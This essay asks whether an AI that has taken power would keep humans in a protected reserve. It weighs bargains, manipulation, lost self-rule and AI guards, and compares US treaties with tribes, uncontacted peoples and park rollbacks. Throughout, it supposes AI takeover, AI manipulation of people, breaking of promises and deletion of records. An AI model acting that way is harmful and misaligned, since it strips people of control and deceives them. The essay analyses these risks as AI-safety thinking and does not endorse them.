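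It makes sense that so few proposals rely on a bargain, because one is useful only when people don't control an AI's goals but the AI still needs something from them. People who can choose the AI's goals don't need a bargain, and they can't enforce one after the AI has won. Even when a bargain is useful, its terms would have to hold as the AI grew more powerful, which would bring back all the earlier problems with unenforceable promises.

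An AI might keep a reserve without any agreement because it was curious about people or wanted to impress somebody else. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, suggests that the AI sustain the conditions humans need to show prospective partners that it respects property. Another hope is that intelligent systems learn to avoid destroying complex things they couldn't rebuild.

People already keep a small reserve of the smallpox virus. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed or handed over their samples until only two official collections remained, both frozen, in the United States and Russia. Governments have repeatedly put off destroying those, partly in case scientists still need them. An AI that was similarly cautious about irreversible loss might keep only our DNA, some brain scans and a few thousand living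 people. If it kept 10,000, that would be one in 800,000 of those alive today.

### Would an AI want us as we are?

Soares suspected, in his exchange with Christiano, that an AI that kept people around might change them to suit itself. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that even fewer horses would have survived the arrival of cars if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, easier to ride and more loving. By the same reasoning, an AI that liked human company might design companions it liked better, or breed people to be more docile. Humans did this when they bred dogs from wolves, and the world now has well over half a billion dogs and perhaps a quarter of a million wolves.

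But some people like wolves because they are wild. The US government brought them back to Yellowstone in 1995, and visitors travel a long way to watch them from a distance. An AI could likewise value people for living as they choose, and altering them would then spoil what it valued. The objection that an AI would alter people is strongest against a zoo, where the AI's tastes decide everything. Reserves that people design in advance could forbid alterations.

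Even so, defining what counts as altering someone would be hard. Moravec's companies compete for human customers, so they learn to predict how people think. He expected them to manipulate people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". After a century of this, people might want very different things, even though nobody had broken a law or touched anyone's brain. A rule against all influence would also ban good doctors and teachers, so the rule would have to cover only harmful influence, and somebody would have to judge which influences were harmful. People who already depended on the companies for most of what they knew would be poorly placed to judge this.

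### A comfortable life without the final say

Teslo's objection to becoming comfortable dependents applies to nearly all these reserves, though not equally. People in Moravec's reserve vote on taxes, but a community that taxes too heavily loses its companies and then its income. In *AI 2040*, people keep ordinary politics but can't overrule the AIs on the largest questions. People in a zoo might have no politics, or only as much as the AI found interesting.

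Losing self-rule lowers E, the value of a safe exit in the earlier bargain, so the promise has to be more reliable for people to accept it. If people have a 0.3 chance of keeping power, and keeping it is worth 10, then holding out has an expected value of 3. Someone who values life in a reserve at less than 3 should refuse even a promise that is certain to be kept. People who disagree about handover may agree about the danger and differ only in how much they value self-rule.

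One reply is that most people have never ruled anything. Monaco relies on France for its defense, and its residents don't seem to find their lives pointless. This reply seems right about individual lives, and a reserve could let people run their own towns, schools and courts. But Monaco's residents can move to a country that controls its own army, while people in a reserve would have no human society to move to that decided its own future.

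A right to leave would help. Moravec offers one on generous terms, and Mindplex describes an open invitation to join the wider civilization. In both cases, though, the people who leave stop being biological humans, so someone who wanted to remain human and live in a self-governing society would have nowhere to go. In Moravec's version, leaving also becomes more dangerous every year because the Exes already out there keep growing.

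### Who would guard a world without AI?

Many people would probably want a reserve to be free of powerful AI, and the AI outside might insist on it to prevent rivals. Somebody would then have to enforce the ban. Suppose that one person in a billion tries to build a forbidden AI each year. With eight billion people, that makes 800 attempts in a century. If the guards stop each attempt with a probability of 99%, the chance that they stop them all is

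0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003.

If the guards stop 99.99% of attempts, the figure rises to about 92%. Human police rarely come close to that rate, so the guards would probably have to be AIs.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* reaches a similar conclusion about space. It takes up a suggestion in *AI 2040* that every probe sent to another star carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Nobody could punish a violation in time over such distances, so Forethought wants guards that prevent every violation and that nobody can challenge. A guard on Earth could get help much sooner. But if it could stop every attempt, people couldn't overrule it either, and the reserve's elected government would resemble Kokotajlo's child king.

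The best reply is to give the guard a very narrow job. In another of Tegmark's scenarios, a "gatekeeper" superintelligence exists only to stop anyone from building a second one, and otherwise interferes as little as possible. People could govern themselves in every other respect. They might reasonably prefer this to having no guard, because if the AIs left, as in Mindplex's scenario, the people who stayed could build another superintelligence and face the original danger again.

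The more computing power a dangerous AI needed, the less the gatekeeper would have to interfere. In Plan A, dangerous AI takes huge numbers of specialized chips, so inspectors can watch a few factories and data centers and leave everyone else alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of the existing chips. But Alexander notes that chips and algorithms improve every year. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could hide what they need in a few scattered machines. He thinks stopping this progress entirely might take measures that seem authoritarian. A gatekeeper would then have to watch what people did on ordinary computers or limit how powerful those computers could be.

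## How have reserves granted by stronger powers fared?

A reserve for humans would depend on a stronger power's promise to leave territory to a whole population indefinitely. Pensioned kings are a weak comparison because a king needs only one house and will die within a few decades. Governments have made more similar promises by setting land aside for Native Americans, for peoples who avoid outsiders, and for wildlife. The stronger side could always enter that land, and often did.

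### How the Sioux lost the Black Hills

The Sioux got their reservation partly by fighting for it. In 1866 and 1867 their leader Red Cloud fought a war against US Army forts along a road through Sioux hunting grounds, and the government settled by promising to abandon the forts and close the road. The treaty, whose text appears in the National Archives' *Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868)*, also set apart about half of present-day South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. The government agreed to keep unauthorized outsiders from settling there or passing through. The treaty required three-quarters of adult Sioux men to sign any sale of the land for it to be valid.

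The Sioux could also hunt in a wide area outside the reservation for as long as it had enough buffalo. Commercial hunters had killed nearly all the buffalo by the mid-1880s, so this right would soon have been worthless even if Congress had left it alone. A promise that depends on a condition is weak if the stronger side can stop that condition from being met.

In 1874 George Custer led an expedition into the Black Hills with miners, who found gold. For a while the army kept other prospectors out, sometimes by force. The Supreme Court's 1980 opinion in the Sioux's lawsuit, which FindLaw reproduces, describes what happened next. Government negotiators offered $6 million for the hills, but the Sioux leaders knew about the gold and would not sell for less than $70 million. In November 1875 President Ulysses Grant decided that soldiers should stop resisting the miners, and ordered that the decision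 be kept secret.

Grant had earlier threatened to resign rather than let prosecutors break his promise to Robert E. Lee. He had made that promise himself, whereas the Sioux treaty predated his presidency. He may also have felt less bound to the Sioux than to a fellow West Point graduate.

That winter, officials ordered Sioux who were hunting legally outside the reservation to return by the end of January. The weather made this impossible, and the government then sent the army after them. The Sioux and Cheyenne wiped out Custer's detachment at the Little Bighorn in June 1876 but could not win the war. The army took the weapons and horses of those who surrendered, which left them dependent on government food. In August, Congress refused to pay for more food until the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. Only 10% of adult Sioux men signed the agreement to give up the land, but Congress made it law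 in 1877.

The government made its 1868 promise because it wanted to end a war. Eight years later, the Sioux had much less to bargain with, and the government that had promised to protect them controlled their food. Humans in a reserve could face similar pressure if they relied on an AI for food, electricity or medicine.

### How tribes lost two-thirds of their land

Gold led the United States to take the Black Hills, but tribes lost far more land through a policy that many of its supporters considered kind. They believed Native Americans would be better off as private farmers. In 1887 Congress began to divide reservations into individual plots, often of 160 acres, and to open the "surplus" to settlers. According to the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Federal Law and Indian Policy Overview*, Native American land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. The National Library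 of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus* puts the loss slightly lower, at more than 86 million acres.

FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* notes that most of this was surplus land. But many families also lost their own plots, some to swindlers and others in forced sales over unpaid state taxes. Tribal land shrank by an average of about 2.2% a year for 47 years. A protector with firm ideas about how people should live can evidently do great harm without meaning to.

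The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache went to court to stop the division of their reservation. Like the Sioux, they had a treaty that required three-quarters of adult men to approve any sale. Government commissioners collected 456 signatures in 1892, and the local agent certified that this was enough, but later figures suggested it was at least 23 short. The tribes also accused the interpreters of telling them they would get $2.50 an acre when the agreement provided only about $1. Congress went ahead with the division in 1900, after changing some of the terms without asking the tribes.

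The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), saw no need to decide whether the tribes were right about the signatures or the interpreters. It held that Congress could override treaties with tribes, and that judges had to presume Congress had acted in "perfect good faith" and could not question its motives. Tribes that felt cheated would have to seek relief from Congress, which had overridden their treaty.

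Congress ended the policy in 1934. If tribal land had kept shrinking at the same rate, only about 17 million acres would have remained by 1981. In 1953 Congress began withdrawing federal recognition from many tribes. The government returned to supporting self-rule in the late 1960s. A reserve that depends on another society's policy has to survive the periods when that policy is most hostile to it.

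### What the courts gave back

The Sioux sued over the Black Hills in 1923, after Congress passed a special law allowing them to, and lost in 1942. They tried again under later laws and won in the Supreme Court in 1980. The Court rejected the presumption of good faith from *Lone Wolf* and upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the hills in 1877, with 5% simple interest for the 103 years since:

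$17.1 million × (1 + 0.05 × 103) ≈ $105 million.

The Supreme Court upheld a payment to the Sioux for the Black Hills but did not return the land. The Sioux want the hills and have refused the money, which has grown to more than $2 billion, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*.

The Creek Nation did better. The U.S. government drove the Creeks out of Georgia and Alabama in the 1830s and promised them a permanent home in what is now Oklahoma. In the twentieth century, Oklahoma treated their reservation as if it no longer existed. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) that the reservation still existed, because Congress had never clearly abolished it. "We hold the government to its word," wrote Justice Neil Gorsuch. The same reasoning covered the reservations of neighboring tribes, about 19 million acres in all, according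 to The ALI Adviser's *Justices toe hard line in affirming reservation status for eastern Oklahoma*.

The ruling decided only who could prosecute Native Americans for serious crimes in the area, which includes most of Tulsa. Private owners kept their land. Gorsuch also accepted that Congress could abolish the reservation if it said so openly. In 2022, after one of the five justices in the majority had died, the Court gave Oklahoma back some of its power to prosecute.

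The Creeks also had some luck, because the people who wanted their land were quarrelling over it. In 1906 some members of Congress apparently hesitated to abolish the reservation because powerful railroad companies might have got part of the land. The Creeks could also recover rights after more than a century because they had survived as a people and their treaties were still law. They now run a police force and three hospitals. An AI that wanted to escape its promises could delete the records, and it would have no reason to overlook an old treaty that was still in force.

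### Peoples who live without outside contact

Uncontacted peoples have no treaties to enforce. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), the most complete survey of them so far, counts at least 196 groups in 10 countries, most of them in the Amazon. Loggers threaten nearly 65% of the groups, miners about 40% and agribusiness around 20%, according to CBS News' *Half of uncontacted Indigenous tribes "could be wiped out" in 10 years*. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world’s 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) reports that logging, mining and drilling for oil and gas together threaten 90%.

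Survival International campaigns for uncontacted peoples, so its warning that half could disappear within a decade is best read as a plea for action. But the count includes only groups that have survived so far, which makes isolation look safer than it has been.

Even friendly visitors can kill uncontacted tribes, because they have little immunity to common diseases. A government that wants to protect them must therefore keep everyone out, including missionaries and doctors. India does this fairly well on North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, by banning anyone from going within about nine kilometers and patrolling the surrounding sea. The islanders also shoot at people who land. In 2018 they killed an American missionary who had repeatedly tried to contact them, as Latin America Bureau's *Profit-seeking threatens to wipe out the world’s last uncontacted tribes* recounts. Indian police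 arrested the fishermen who had taken him there and left the islanders alone.

The people of North Sentinel Island could not hold off the Indian Navy with arrows, so they depend on India's restraint. India gives up little by leaving them alone, since the island covers only about 60 square kilometers and has no harbor. Great Nicobar, in the same island chain, lies near one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The Shompen, a few hundred people who mostly avoid outsiders, live there. In 2022 the Indian government approved a container port, an airport and a new town on Great Nicobar.

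Brazil's record is also mixed, and marking a border evidently doesn't help much unless somebody guards it. In June and July 2026, after decades of delay, government agents spent 60 days marking the borders of the Kawahiva people's 411,000-hectare territory, according to Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026). Mongabay's *Ituna/Itatá invasion escalates as Indigenous Land faces fires and illegal clearing* (2026) reports that by early September, more than 500 people had invaded Ituna/Itatá, another isolated people's land, where they cut roads, set fires and threatened federal agents, although a federal court had already ordered the government to act.

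Peru's government recently blocked a proposal to protect the territory of the Mashco Piro, who number around 750 and may be the world's largest uncontacted group (Heath, 2026, *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people’s territory*). Indigenous leaders fear that loggers will move in (ABC News, 2026, *Peru's move to reconsider protections for Mashco Piro raises fears*). Critics say that governments neglect such peoples because they don't vote and other people want their land (quoted in Grattan, 2025, *Uncontacted Indigenous Groups Could Vanish Within A Decade Without Help*).

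Voters sometimes defend such reserves. In a 2023 referendum, 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop oil drilling in part of Yasuní National Park, where two uncontacted groups live. Hardly any of these voters will ever meet those groups, and the country gave up a good deal of revenue. But the government then said it would need until 2029 to close the wells.

### Parks that governments took back

Wildlife reserves have kept their legal status better than Native American reservations did. In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (2019), Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues documented 3,749 cases between 1892 and 2018 in which governments shrank protected areas, abolished them or loosened their rules. Governments in 73 countries removed about 520,000 square kilometers from protection and weakened the rules on another 1.66 million. Industrial projects such as mines, oil wells and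 dams prompted 62% of the cases.

By 2024, protected areas covered 17.6% of the world's land and inland waters, or about 24 million square kilometers. Governments have removed protection from an area equal to only about 2% of that. In 2022, nearly all governments agreed to raise the share to 30% by 2030. But rollbacks are becoming more common, since 78% happened after 2000, although better records and the growing number of parks probably explain part of the increase.

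Some protections have changed from one president to the next. Several tribes had campaigned for the creation of Bears Ears National Monument in Utah. President Donald Trump cut its area by about 85% in 2017, and President Joe Biden restored it in 2021. In 2025 the Justice Department concluded that presidents may abolish national monuments.

Governments are also less generous than the overall numbers suggest. In *High and Far* (2009), Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff compared the locations of protected areas in 147 countries and found that most countries favored high, steep land far from roads and cities. Much of that land would have stayed fairly wild without legal protection. Other researchers found in 2018 that roads, farms and towns were putting intense pressure on about a third of all protected land.

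### Would an AI have the same reasons for restraint?

Whether a reserve lasts seems to depend most on the value of its land. The Sioux kept the Black Hills until miners found gold there, and North Sentinel has little that India wants. Earth would be more like the Black Hills while an AI still needed its mines and factories, and more like North Sentinel if the AI later moved its industry into space.

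New technology can also make worthless land valuable. The Navajo reservation dates from 1868, when uranium had few uses. Between 1944 and 1986, companies dug nearly 30 million tons of uranium ore there and left more than 500 abandoned mines. A superintelligence would probably find new uses for matter much faster than people do.

Even a small risk of this kind adds up over time. Suppose that in each decade there is a 5% chance that the stronger side finds a new reason to want a reserve, and that it gives in to the temptation half the time. The chance that the reserve lasts n decades is

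0.975ⁿ,

which is about 78% after a century but only 8% after a thousand years. The reservations and parks described here are all less than 200 years old, and humanity would need its reserve to last much longer.

Courts and sympathizers helped because the stronger society was divided. Gorsuch and four other justices could rule against Oklahoma, and Ecuador's voters could overrule an oil company. Humans could hope for such allies only if there were several AIs with different values. People could try to arrange this when they train AIs, but doing so would also make a war between AIs more likely.

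Outside pressure would be even harder to reproduce, because a victorious AI might have no other governments to answer to. Peru does, and in September 2026 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held hearings on whether it had violated the rights of the Mashco Piro and two other peoples, according to Mongabay's *Peru faces hearing over threats to uncontacted Indigenous groups in the Amazon* (2026).

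Native Americans could also appeal to ideas that their conquerors shared. They hired lawyers, quoted the Constitution and accused the government of breaking its word, and many other Americans understood why breaking it was shameful. Grant's order to keep his decision confidential suggests he expected trouble if people found out. An AI might understand the same arguments but not care about them.

Animals can't argue with us, so their treatment may be a better guide to what humans could expect from an AI with alien values. Yellowstone, which Congress made the first national park in 1872, had only about two dozen wild bison by 1902. Its managers protected them, brought in others from private herds and built up a population that now numbers in the thousands. But in 1926 rangers killed the last of the park's original wolves, partly because people preferred elk. Both species lived on protected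 land, but their survival there depended on how people felt about them at the time.
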